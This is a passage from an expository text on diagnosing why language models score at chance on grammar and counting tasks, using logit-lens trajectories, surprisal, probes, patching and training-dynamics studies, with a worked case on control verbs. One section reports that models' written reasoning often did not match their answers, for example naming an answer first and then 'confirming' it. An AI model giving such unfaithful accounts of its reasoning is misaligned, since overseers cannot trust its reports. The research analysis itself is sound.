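Over a matched pair of phrases, a model's preference for "the dog" splits into an effect of structure and a fixed preference, and with a lens a researcher can calculate both at every layer. The table shows invented values for four models with twelve layers, with the effect of structure first and the fixed preference for "the dog" second:

| What happens in the model | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
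|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never works out who chased whom | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| A late layer erases a correct analysis | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| A late bias outweighs a correct analysis | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 2 |
| The analysis builds up too slowly | 0 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 | 0.5 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

All four models always answer "the dog" and score 50%. By looking at the earlier layers, we can tell the first model from the second and see whether the fourth model's analysis was still growing, which we can't do from the final layer alone.

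A flat curve doesn't prove that the model is guessing, because the lens detects only information that already favours one answer word over another. A state could encode that the cat is the chaser without yet raising the score of *cat*. A curve that is still rising at the last layer is only weak evidence of slow convergence, since preferences may also sharpen near the end on easy sentences. Researchers should therefore compare it with the curve for sentences the model gets right.

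Researchers should also average over all the pairs, because sorting the items by the model's answer separates the curves even if the model is guessing. Finding that some layer favoured the right answer is not enough to rule out guessing. If the preference at each of twelve layers were an independent coin flip, at least one layer would favour the right answer on 99.98% of items. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it would still be well above one half.

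### Springfield, Chicago and changes of mind

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) is the most systematic study of these trajectories and compares them with human behaviour. Hu and colleagues applied the logit lens to 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Many of their questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known.

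They measured the preference for the right answer over the tempting one, again as a difference in log-probability, and defined two measures from it. The first, "change of mind", starts at the layer that most favours the wrong answer and measures how far the preference has moved back by the last layer, counting movement only up to zero, where the two answers are equally likely. If the preference runs −0.5, −2, −1, 1.5 over four layers, the change of mind is 2. If the last value is −1 instead, the change of mind is 1 even though the model still answers "Chicago", so a positive value doesn't mean that the model reached the right answer.

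"Time to decision" is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the right answer. (The printed formula takes the latest qualifying layer, which would always be the last one, so it presumably means the earliest.) The measure gives the last layer's number both when the model settles on the right answer only at that layer and when it never does. This makes the measure hard to interpret for a model near chance unless the researcher separates right answers from wrong ones.

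Both measures were generally higher on questions with a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind was not higher for syllogisms or for questions about the gender of people in various professions. On questions about capital cities, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the right one later. Throughout their layers, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one.

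Hu and colleagues then tested whether the trajectories help predict how people respond to the same questions. In one experiment, 56 people typed the names of capitals while a program logged every keystroke. In another, from earlier research, 108 people classified animals, including whales, by moving a mouse to a category such as "mammal" or "fish". The researchers first predicted people's accuracy, response times, use of the backspace key and mouse movements from the model's final layer alone. Adding a measure of the trajectory improved many of these predictions, though many combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing. Larger models did not always predict people better.

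The trajectories therefore contain information that the final probabilities don't. People and models may still go through different steps, because both could have trouble for a shared reason, such as how often people write about Chicago. None of the tasks tests grammar, so researchers would still have to show that the measures work on sentences like *the dog that the cat chased*.

### A late change in a count

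Counting is another task outside grammar, and because its answer is a single number, a change between layers is easy to see. Venkatesh argues that small models correctly encode the number of words in a list, but that one late feed-forward block then overwrites it. The evidence is stronger for one of the models than for another.

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. When the list contained *apple* ten times, the lens's top number was "14" at layer 22, the correct "10" at layers 24 and 25, and "14" again at layer 26. The model answered "14". Comparing the state before and after each part of layer 26 showed that the feed-forward block, not the attention heads, caused the switch from "10" to "14".

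Venkatesh then replaced the block's output with its average output for lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 repeated words, the model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three answers were right and the others were off by one, so the state must have contained fairly good information about the list's length. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also corrected the answer for ten words, and the block then pushed towards the right number.

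Even here, the lens's leading number just before the block was "10" for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it was not an exact count. With the instruction reworded, it was again "10" before the block, but this time the model answered correctly, so the same lens reading can come before a right or a wrong answer.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which always answered "8" for ten-word lists, the lens shows no sign that the block overwrote a correct count. The leading number just before the block was "12" for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. Switching the block off never corrected a wrong answer, and it changed a correct "8" to "7". The claim that this model had the right count depends on the probes, which may have detected only the length of the list.

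Most of the layer-by-layer results come from one prompt per condition, so they show what a late override can look like but not how often it causes counting errors.

Dai and Fan found a more gradual loss in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained a linear readout on sequences short enough for each model to count, then applied it to longer ones. In the earliest layer they tested, the estimate for longer sequences rose with the true count, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 of the rate for the shorter ones in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. No layer contained an exact count that a later one could overwrite. On shorter sequences, gpt-oss-20b did use some of the count information. Patching in another sequence's last few items made it continue from that sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases.

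### Surprisal at the word that settles the structure

A model also gives a prediction after every word, before anyone asks it a question. Its surprisal at a word w measures how unexpected the word was:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In a garden-path sentence, surprisal should be high at the word that rules out the tempting analysis. Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, used sentences in four versions:

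| Version | Invented surprisal at *was impressed* |
|---|---|
| *The artist painted a portrait was impressed with the work* | 12 bits |
| *The artist that was painted a portrait was impressed with the work* | 6 bits |
| *The artist drawn a portrait was impressed with the work* | 7 bits |
| *The artist that was drawn a portrait was impressed with the work* | 5 bits |

In the first version, *painted* looks like the main verb until *was impressed* shows that someone painted a portrait for the artist. *Drawn* can't be the main verb on its own, so the third version is much less misleading. Leaving out *that was* adds 6 bits with *painted* and 2 with *drawn*. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the general effect of leaving out *that was*, so the remaining 4 bits are due to the misleading analysis.

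Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three older kinds of neural network. All of them showed the expected pattern on most items, as did people's average reaction times. Measuring surprisal requires no instructions or answer options, so a bias towards "yes" can't hide the effect. Surprisal can therefore reveal sensitivity to structure in a model that scores at chance on questions. Pythia-70M, which Hanna and Mueller tested, is a likely example, because its grammatical features controlled which continuation it favoured even though it scored exactly 50% on yes/no questions. Wilcox and colleagues asked no comprehension questions, so their results don't show whether their models would score at chance on questions about the same sentences.

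High surprisal at *was* shows only that the model had favoured the wrong analysis. Surprisal depends on the model's prediction before it reads *was*, so it can't show whether the model then found the right analysis. To test that, a researcher has to measure surprisal at a later word that depends on the revised analysis. After *While the men hunted the fox ran into the woods and*, a model that has made the fox the subject of *ran* should find *was* less surprising than *were*. The first noun, *men*, and the nearest noun, *woods*, are both plural, so a model that simply matched the verb to either one would find *were* less surprising. A model that passes this test may still interpret the sentence as saying that the men hunted the fox, which is the error the usual comprehension question checks for.

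Word-by-word measures can also miss knowledge that shows up later. On sentences like *The lawyer that the mayors hired is*, people's reaction times distinguished *is* from *are* no better than chance. Wilcox and colleagues note that people generally did better in an earlier study that asked them to choose the more natural of two complete sentences. So the lack of an effect at one word is weak evidence that a reader or model hasn't worked out the structure.

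### What written steps can show

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the first wrong step suggests where its procedure fails. For *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*, it might list three nouns and three verbs, correctly pair *student* with *liked*, and then wrongly write that the man called the teacher. If the model makes the same error on many sentences of this type but not on easier ones, that is better evidence of a partial procedure than the final score.

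However, the written steps may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A model could settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it, or it could write correct steps and answer on some other basis. An explanation that a model writes after answering can't have contributed to the answer. Even if the model does follow its written steps, it may use a different procedure when it answers immediately.

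Dai and Fan provide evidence of such mismatches in counting. They collected the written reasoning behind 697 wrong counts and classified it with help from a language model:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model named an answer first and then "confirmed" it, or described a method without doing any counting | 104 |
| The model counted a list it was writing itself, not the one in the prompt | 247 |
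| The model made a slip in a real count | 151 |
| The model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or its answer never reached the reply | 195 |

The errors in real counts look most like a partly working procedure. In 95 of these cases, the model divided the list into groups and got the size of the last group wrong. In the other 56, it used a valid rule, such as adding one to the number of commas, but hadn't counted the commas.

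In 434 of the 697 cases, the answer did not follow from the visible steps. Some correct answers had the same problem. Of 80 correct answers on sequences longer than the model could reliably count, 30 came without a completed count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the summaries may cause part of the mismatch.

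Reasoning did not generally help the models count. Across 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in the longest sequence they could reliably count was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. When the task was to track objects as they swapped places, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models, and the median model could handle 4.6 times as many swaps. Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a particular place in the input, which is easy with named objects but not with a hundred identical letters. The words of a nested clause are mostly distinct, so parsing one should be more like tracking objects than counting. This fits the gains some models made on nested clauses when they used reasoning.

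A researcher can test whether a written step affects the answer by editing it. If the trace contains "the student liked the teacher", the researcher can change it to "the teacher liked the student" and let the model continue. If the answer to "Who did the student like?" stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

### How long guessing can look like success

Dai and Fan also calculated how easily a model that guesses could appear to count. Suppose it has a probability of at most q, below one half, of hitting the exact number at each of k lengths, and that its guesses are independent. The chance that it is right at more than half of those lengths is then at most:

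exp(−k × D), where D = ½ ln(½ / q) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − q))

If the model can always narrow the count to four numbers and picks one at random, q is 1/4 and D is about 0.144. It then has a less than one in a thousand chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths. The median model in the study could reliably count to 50, so this kind of guessing is very unlikely to explain a typical result.

The same calculation shows why two-option grammar tests are so uninformative. With q equal to one half, D is zero, so the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. If a question about a deeply nested sentence has five equally likely candidates, D rises to about 0.223. A guesser would then get more than half of 40 such questions right less than once in 7,000 tries. The bound applies only to guessing, so a surface rule could still explain a model's right answers.

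### Progress in training that accuracy doesn't show

Process measures across training give the clearest evidence that a network at chance may already have learned something useful. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parity. Each input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the values at k hidden positions. With three hidden positions, a network that has found two of them and multiplies those values is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, because the third value is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

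In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. None of a million runs succeeded very early, as a few should have by luck if the networks had been trying out combinations at random. The weights changed steadily throughout. At the start of training, the average signal for adjusting them can already differ between the relevant positions and the others, and repeated steps amplify the difference. The largest change in any weight since the start grew during the plateau, and it followed a different course when the networks trained on random answers.

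For a simplified network with at least three hidden positions, Barak and colleagues proved how long the plateau lasts. Let T(0.49) be the time until the error rate falls to 49%, and T(0) the time until it reaches zero. Then:

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2))

As the list gets longer, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the network spends nearly all of its training within one percentage point of chance.

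Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a small transformer was learning before its accuracy rose. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The transformer soon memorised the answers for the 30% of possible number pairs it trained on, but it did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

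The finished network turns each number into a position on a circle, adds two numbers by adding their angles, and finds the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest. It does this at five frequencies w and combines the results. Removing those five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, and removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance.

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to measure the network's error with only the five frequencies kept, and with only those frequencies removed. Both errors changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs rose. Accuracy on new pairs jumped after the network had learned the general method, while training was removing the memorised answers. For a time, then, the network had a largely working method that did not determine its answers.

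*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) measured how often BERT's attention heads linked words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. In three training runs, this measure rose sharply at around 20,000 steps, and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

They tested whether the first change was necessary for the second by penalising attention between grammatically linked words during training. With the penalty, the later rise in accuracy did not happen. But the penalty also makes it harder for the model to move any information between those words, so it may have blocked more than the structure they measured. Across training runs, models with more of this attention were not better at grammar. Encouraging this attention throughout training also made the final model worse.

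More recent studies show that models can keep changing internally long after their accuracy has stopped rising. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of training text, while its hidden states kept changing up to 3 trillion. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed ten training runs of Pythia-410M. Median accuracy on agreement reached 96.9% by step 2,000, within the first 2% of training, and the set of components responsible for agreement then shrank. A change in a model's internal states is therefore not enough evidence that its accuracy will improve.

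The Pythia runs also show how scoring can make a fixed preference look like guessing. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. Up to step 512, every run scored below 2%. The models must have preferred the same verb form almost regardless of the subject, which would have scored about 50% on an ordinary balanced test.

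### From a possible partial procedure to an actual one

The parity and addition experiments show that a network can score at or near chance while making substantial internal progress. They don't show that any particular language model at chance on object relatives has made such progress. The networks in those experiments eventually succeeded, whereas a language model that has finished training may have stopped improving or may never have begun to learn the construction. Progress over training also differs from progress through a single sentence, so a half-trained network doesn't necessarily carry out the first half of the procedure it will eventually learn.

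The measures usually depend on the model eventually succeeding. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically work out the mechanism at the end of training and then look for it in earlier copies of the model. If a model never learns to interpret object relatives, they have no finished mechanism to look for.

Models with published training checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo, allow a direct test. A researcher could find a checkpoint that handles object relatives, identify the components that assign the roles, and measure those components in earlier checkpoints that score at chance. Training a copy of the model on shuffled text would show how much the measurements rise when there is no grammar to learn. If a model is still at chance when training ends, the researcher would have to look for a mechanism identified in a larger model, but the smaller model might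 have been developing a different one.

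## A worked case: who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave"

In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary is the one who should leave, but in *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John. *Leave* has no stated subject in either sentence, so the reader has to take one from the main clause. Linguists call this relation control. *Told* is an object-control verb because its object is the understood subject of *leave*, while *promised* is a subject-control verb.

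A reader who follows the nearest-noun rule, choosing the noun closest to the infinitive, will get *told* right and *promised* wrong. The linguist Peter Rosenbaum proposed a version of this rule as a principle of grammar in 1967. According to Stiebels (*Towards a typology of complement control*, 2007), many linguists then treated *promise* as an exception, although verbs of commitment as a class behave like it. In 1969 Carol Chomsky found that children aged 5 to 10 regularly misread *promised* sentences as if they contained *told*. Adults seem to have no such trouble. Delgado, Raposo and Santos (*Assessing Intervention Effects in Sentence Processing*, 2021) tested 69 adult speakers of Portuguese and found that subject control, as with *promised*, was no harder than object control, as with *told*.

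The rule also works on most of the text that models learn from. In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) searched a million sentences of web text and found 10,435 with object control and 209 with subject control. The nearest-noun rule would be right on 98% of these. Yet the largest group of models tested did better on subject control, as if they were choosing the first noun. In *Dependency resolution at the syntax-semantics interface*, de-Dios-Flores, García-Amboage and Garcia (2023) found the nearest-noun pattern in BERT-like models of Spanish and Galician. A researcher therefore can't assume which surface rule a model will use.

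### Three measurements of 48 sentences

In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (September 2026), Zhenyan Lu, He Wang and Xiaohui Huang use control to ask whether a model that fails lacks the structure or has it and doesn't use it. They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with object control and half with subject control. They tested seven main models: Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, both versions of Google's Gemma-4 E4B, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B. They took three measurements:

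- **Behaviour.** In the question format, they asked "Who is understood to leave early?" and compared the probabilities of the two names. In the paraphrase format, they compared *John is understood to leave early* with *Mary is understood to leave early*.
- **Output readout.** They applied the logit lens at every layer and kept the score of the best layer.
- **Probe.** They trained linear probes on the hidden states of the two nouns and the verb, in five combinations, and kept the best combination and layer.

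In each of the seven models, the best probe did at least as well as the best readout, which did at least as well as average behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who leaves but often fail to use this information in their answers.

The published accuracies for the Qwen models convert to whole numbers of sentences. Each type has 24 sentences, and on object control the right answer is always the nearer noun:

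| Model and format | Object control: right (nearer noun) | Subject control: right | Subject control: wrong (nearer noun) | Both types: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base, questions | 9 | 17 | 7 | 26 of 48 |
| 0.6B base, paraphrases | 18 | 13 | 11 | 31 of 48 |
| 0.6B instruct, questions | 14 | 6 | 18 | 20 of 48 |
| 0.6B instruct, paraphrases | 17 | 12 | 12 | 29 of 48 |
| 14B instruct, questions | 20 | 19 | 5 | 39 of 48 |
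| 14B instruct, paraphrases | 23 | 14 | 10 | 37 of 48 |

A model that chooses the nearer noun at the same rate in both types has a pooled accuracy of 50%, no matter how strongly it prefers that noun. The last column therefore can't reveal such a preference.

### Six right out of 24

The instruction-tuned 0.6B model answered 6 of the 24 subject-control questions correctly. Someone flipping a coin would do that badly or worse about 1% of the time, so the score suggests that the model was following a wrong rule. Pooling these questions with the object-control ones hides this, because the model got 20 of all 48 right, and a coin-flipper's score would be at least that far from 24 about 31% of the time.

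A model that always chose the nearest noun would have got all 24 object-control questions right, but this one got 14. It chose the nearer noun 14 times on object control and 18 times on subject control, which is two thirds of all the questions. Random guessing would favour one noun or the other that strongly about 3% of the time. The difference between 14 and 18 is well within chance, so there is no sign that the verb affected the answer in the right direction. The model seems to be guessing about control, with a moderate preference for the nearer noun.

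Even that preference is uncertain. Lu and colleagues single out this score because it is the furthest below its probe. With seven models, two formats and two types of control, they had 28 scores to choose from. If all 28 came from independent coin flips, at least one would be 6 of 24 or lower about 27% of the time. The 24 sentences also come from only eight sets of translations, which makes extreme scores more likely.

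The preference also changes with the method and between versions of the model, so whatever rule these small models follow is not stable. The same model favoured the nearer noun under contrastive scoring, but not in a forced choice averaged over both option orders. When it had to choose a label instead, again averaged over both orders, it was right on 48% of object control and 65% of subject control, the opposite of what the nearest-noun rule predicts. On questions, the base version chose the nearer noun only 16 times out of 48.

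### Fourteen right out of 24

The 14B model got 14 of the 24 subject-control paraphrases right, and random guessing would do at least that well 27% of the time. But the model's choices depended on the type of control. It chose the nearer noun on 23 of the 24 object-control sentences and only 10 of the 24 subject-control ones. If its choices were unrelated to the type of control, a difference at least this large in the right direction would occur about once in 23,000 times.

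The sensitivity measure d′, used earlier for yes/no judgements, separates this ability from the preference. If choosing the nearer noun counts as "yes", H is 23/24 and F is 10/24 for the paraphrases, so d′ is 1.94. For the questions, H is 20/24 and F is 5/24, so d′ is 1.78. The model distinguished the two types about equally well in both formats, but it chose the nearer noun more often on the paraphrases (33 times out of 48) than on the questions (25 out of 48). Under the usual assumptions behind d′, a model with a d′ of 1.94 and no preference for either noun would score about 83% on both types.

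The low score therefore seems to come mainly from a preference that depends on the format. In the published example of a paraphrase item, John is option A and Mary is option B, so favouring the second option would look the same as favouring the nearer noun. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both option orders, the model scored 94% on subject control in the forced choice and 96% when choosing labels. They write that scaling to 14B does not close the subject-control gap, but it nearly disappears in these two results. However, the problem also appears outside the paraphrases. Under contrastive scoring, the 14B model got 22 right on object control and 12 on subject control.

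Some of the answers marked wrong may also be legitimate readings. The published Chinese example of subject control uses *daying*, which can mean "promise" or "allow". If Zhang San allows Li Si to leave, Li Si is the one who leaves, and a model that gives this answer has understood the sentence. The study reports no answers from native speakers, so it doesn't show how often people choose this reading.

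### How much of the gap comes from picking the best probe

The behaviour score is an average over two formats, whereas the readout and probe scores are each the best of many attempts. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so there were about 40 attempts for the readout and, with five combinations of states per layer, about 200 for the probe. If every attempt were an independent set of 48 coin flips, the best readout would score about 65% on average and the best probe about 70%. The scores would then fall in the reported order even if no layer contained anything useful.

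Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller. Still, the best probes for both Gemma models and the instruction-tuned Llama scored between 60% and 67%, and selecting the best probe could produce such scores by itself. The other four models' probes scored from 81% to 100%, which is too high for selection alone to explain.

The order also fails with a prompt that didn't set a task, where the readout was no better than behaviour for the 14B model and slightly worse or no better for the 0.6B base model. In the main results, the 14B model's best readout was 0.792, equal to its average behaviour and slightly below its score on questions. There is no evidence that the logit lens found right answers in this model's earlier layers that were missing from its final answers. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that the final step fails to use information that the model can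 express through its own output readout.

They also conclude that instruction tuning harms a model's use of structure more than its encoding of structure. In the 0.6B model, the behavioural score fell by 14.1% and the probe score by 11.2%. Counted in sentences, however, the behavioural score fell by an average of four out of 48 and the probe score by five. Which one fell more depends on whether the loss is measured as a percentage of the starting score or as a number of sentences.

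### What the probe had learned

The verb alone is enough to show who leaves, so a probe could succeed by recognising individual verbs. This is easy for subject control because all eight German test sentences of this type use *versprach* ("promised"), and four of the eight English ones use *promised*.

Lu and colleagues checked for this by removing every sentence with a given verb from the training data and testing the probe on those sentences. The table shows accuracy on subject control, averaged over three training runs:

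| Model | One sentence held out at a time | One verb held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 92% | 50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 90% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 92% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 63% | 8% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 61% | 15% |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 99% | 97% |

In the six smaller models, the probes fail on verbs they weren't trained on. Some score far below 50%, perhaps because removing *versprach* leaves 24 object-control sentences and 16 subject-control ones in the training data. A probe that has learned nothing useful about the new verb will tend to predict "object".

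This matters most for the small Qwen model, which has the study's largest gap between behaviour (25%) and the probe (90%). The 90% mostly shows that the hidden states record which verb is in the sentence. A model can hardly avoid recording the verb, and doing so isn't the same as working out who leaves.

Lu and colleagues also report that object control passes the held-out-verb test in every model, but the design almost guarantees that result. The 48 sentences use 32 different verbs, nine of them in the subject-control sentences. The other 23 verbs cover 24 object-control sentences, so holding out a verb nearly always means holding out a single sentence, as in the original test.

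The result for the 14B model is much stronger. Over the three runs, its probe was right on 70 of 72 subject-control predictions. Of those 72, 24 were for *versprach*, and the probe got at least 22 of them right even though its training data included no German subject-control sentences. The model must represent something that *versprach* shares with subject-control verbs in English and Chinese.

That shared property might still belong to the verb rather than to the person who leaves. *Promise*-type verbs commit the speaker to something, while *tell*-type verbs direct the listener. A model could represent this difference without ever linking John to *leave*. In the test, every subject-control sentence has a *promise*-type verb and every object-control sentence has a *tell*-type verb, so holding out verbs can't show whether the model represents who leaves or only the type of verb.

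### Steering and patching

To test whether the models use what the probes detect, Lu and colleagues added each probe's direction to the hidden states. In the instruction-tuned 0.6B model, adding or subtracting it at up to five times the normal variation didn't correct any of the 18 wrong subject-control answers or make any of the 14 right object-control answers wrong.

But this probe had failed on new verbs, so its direction may have little to do with who leaves, and we would expect a null result. Steering the 14B model would be a more useful test because its probe did generalise, but the study gives detailed steering results only for the 0.6B model.

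For the patching experiments, which covered four models, they replaced the states at both nouns and the verb with states from another sentence in the same language and with the same type of control. They compared donor sentences that the model had answered correctly with donors it had answered wrongly:

lift = share of answers corrected by right-answer donors − share corrected by wrong-answer donors

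The largest lift on subject-control questions was 0.37, at layer 26 of the instruction-tuned 0.6B model. The lift is a difference between two correction rates, not a 37-point rise in accuracy. The model had answered only six of these questions correctly, so at most six sentences, across three languages, could serve as right-answer donors.

Both kinds of donor are also subject-control sentences, in which the subject leaves whether or not the model answers correctly. The lift therefore can't come from a difference in the control relation. It shows that some states carry whatever made the model answer correctly, which might be a representation of who leaves or a tendency to choose the first name.

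In the two base models, the lift peaked at 0.24 (Llama) and 0.21 (Qwen), at or near the layer where the probe worked best. In the two instruction-tuned models, it peaked about ten layers later, and Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning moves usable information to later layers. For the 0.6B model, they measure the delay from layer 16, where the probe for both types of control worked best. The probe for subject control alone worked best at layer 19, and the delay measured from there is seven layers.

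The 14B results are weaker. On subject control, the lift was between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27, too flat to locate a peak with confidence. On object control, it was −0.42 at two layers, so wrong-answer donors corrected more answers than right-answer donors did. There were only five wrong subject-control answers and four wrong object-control answers to correct, so one unusual sentence could change the results considerably.

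### Which explanations survive

For the instruction-tuned 0.6B model, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't work out who leaves and has an unstable preference for one of the nouns. A strict nearest-noun rule doesn't fit its answers to the object-control questions. The model may have a partial procedure that stops after it recognises the verb. It may also represent who leaves in a form that these probes missed, but the study provides no good evidence for that.

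The 14B model's answers depend strongly on the type of verb, so it is neither guessing about control nor following the nearest-noun rule. In some formats, a preference for the nearer noun, or for the option listed second, overrides the information about the verb. The published totals also can't rule out that the model handles some verbs fully and others not at all. "Encoded but not decoded" fits this model only in a limited sense. The model clearly encodes the verb's type and uses it in most of its answers, but it may or may not encode who leaves.

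### An experiment that separates the verb from the person

The same verb can allow either person to leave. Landau, in *Control*, gives examples in which *be allowed to* reverses the usual roles. If she promises him *to be allowed to take a picture*, he takes the picture, and if he asks her *to be allowed to take a picture*, he takes it too. Linguists call this control shift, and it yields a set of four sentences in which neither the verb nor the phrase *be allowed to* settles the answer alone:

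| Sentence | Who leaves | Nearest-noun rule | Verb type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *John promised Mary to leave* | John | Mary | John |
| *John promised Mary to be allowed to leave* | Mary | Mary | John |
| *John asked Mary to leave* | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| *John asked Mary to be allowed to leave* | John | Mary | Mary |

A model that uses the nearest-noun rule and one that considers only the verb's type both score 50%, but they fail on different sentences. The researcher should also present each set with the names swapped and with the options in both orders, and should record the difference in log-probability between the options as well as the model's choices.

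Native speakers have to check the sentences first. Stiebels notes that *The pupil asked the teacher to leave early* can mean that the pupil wants to leave, and that German speakers accept control shift more readily than English speakers. German may therefore be the best language for the test, and its strongest trigger for a shift is the verb *dürfen* ("be allowed to"). The standard sentences could follow de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, who used 12 verbs of each type that had shown robust preferences in an earlier test on people.

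In all four of these sentences, the noun nearest the infinitive is also the object. In passives such as *Mary was told by John to leave*, John is nearer to the infinitive, but Mary is the one who leaves. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used such passives to distinguish models that follow word order from models that choose the person receiving the instruction.

The next step is to train a probe on the sentences without *be allowed to* and test it on the ones with it, using verbs that were not in its training data. A probe that detects the verb's type should get nearly all of the new sentences wrong, while one that detects who leaves should get nearly all of them right. A score near 50% would be inconclusive, because the extra words may change the model's internal states in other ways.

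Patching can then show whether the answer depends on the same information. The recipient is *John promised Mary to leave*, and the researcher replaces its state at the full stop, before the question appears, with the state from each of the other three sentences:

| Donor | Effect if the state carries who leaves | Effect if it carries the verb's type |
|---|---|---|
| *John asked Mary to leave* | Towards Mary | Towards Mary |
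| *John promised Mary to be allowed to leave* | Towards Mary | None |
| *John asked Mary to be allowed to leave* | None | Towards Mary |

The researcher should average these effects over all the sentences, including those the model gets wrong, and repeat the patch at other words and layers. Testing the patch on a model that answers all four kinds correctly can show whether it reaches the states that matter. If the patch does reach them, and the 14B model's preference changes with the person who leaves while its answer stays the same, the model has worked out who leaves but a bias is outweighing the result. If a probe can read who leaves but the preference doesn't change, the 14B model would be a much better example of a structure encoded but not used. For the 0.6B model, a probe that follows only the verb and a preference that never changes with the person would support the simpler explanation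 that the model never works out who leaves.

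## What each diagnosis implies for repairing the failure

The two Qwen3 models in *Encoded but Not Decoded* probably need different repairs. The 14B model already distinguishes *promised* from *told*, so correcting its preference for one noun might remove most of its errors. Probes of the 0.6B model's hidden states can often predict who leaves too, but they mostly fail on *promised*-type sentences when the verb is new to the probes, so they may be detecting only the verb. If so, the 0.6B model would have to learn the construction, because the same correction would probably leave it near chance.

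### From cheap tests to costly ones

The order of the tests matters because a badly chosen question can distort the result of every later test. Changing the question and sorting the answers also take the least effort, because they require only the model's outputs.

| Test | Result | Diagnosis it supports | Rival it leaves open | Repair it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the format | The score rises well above chance on the same sentences | Format problem | The new format gives the answer away | Keep the new question |
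| 2. Split the items | The model gives one answer almost every time | Response bias | The model has no analysis for the bias to hide | Move the threshold between the answers |
| | Some constructions are nearly all right and others nearly all wrong | Surface rule | A partial procedure that gives the same answers | Training examples that contradict the rule |
| 3. Probe the failed items | A probe finds the structure, even with new words and constructions | Unused representation | The probe learned the task itself | Light fine-tuning or a changed readout |
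| | No probe finds it, though the same probes work on a model that succeeds | Missing structure | The information has another form or location | More training data or a different architecture |
| 4. Intervene | Changing the structure shifts the preference but not the answer | A bias outweighs the analysis | The change carried something else | Move the threshold |
| | Nothing shifts, though the same change works on a model that succeeds | Unused representation | The model uses another copy of the information | Light fine-tuning or a changed readout |
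| 5. Follow the process | The right answer is still gaining at the last layer, or written steps fail at the same point each time | Unfinished computation | Preferences also sharpen late on easy sentences | Written steps or more layers |

A negative result in the first test is useful too. In their earlier garden-path study, Amouyal and colleagues had models answer comprehension questions about the sentences, paraphrase them, and generate images of them. The results were similar across the tasks, so the question format can't fully explain the errors.

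### A chance score that one number repairs

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logical arguments. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%.

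The model never said "no", because it scored "yes" higher than "no" on every item. But the gap between the two scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions. In a random pair of one valid and one altered conclusion, the valid one had the larger gap 89% of the time. Villuri and colleagues raised the gap required for a "yes" from zero to about 2.9. They chose this threshold using 29 of the 30 argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 30. Accuracy rose to 81%.

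Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and also raised accuracy to 81%. They moved the average gap from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, but kept the items in roughly the same order. Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, so it probably added some computation as well.

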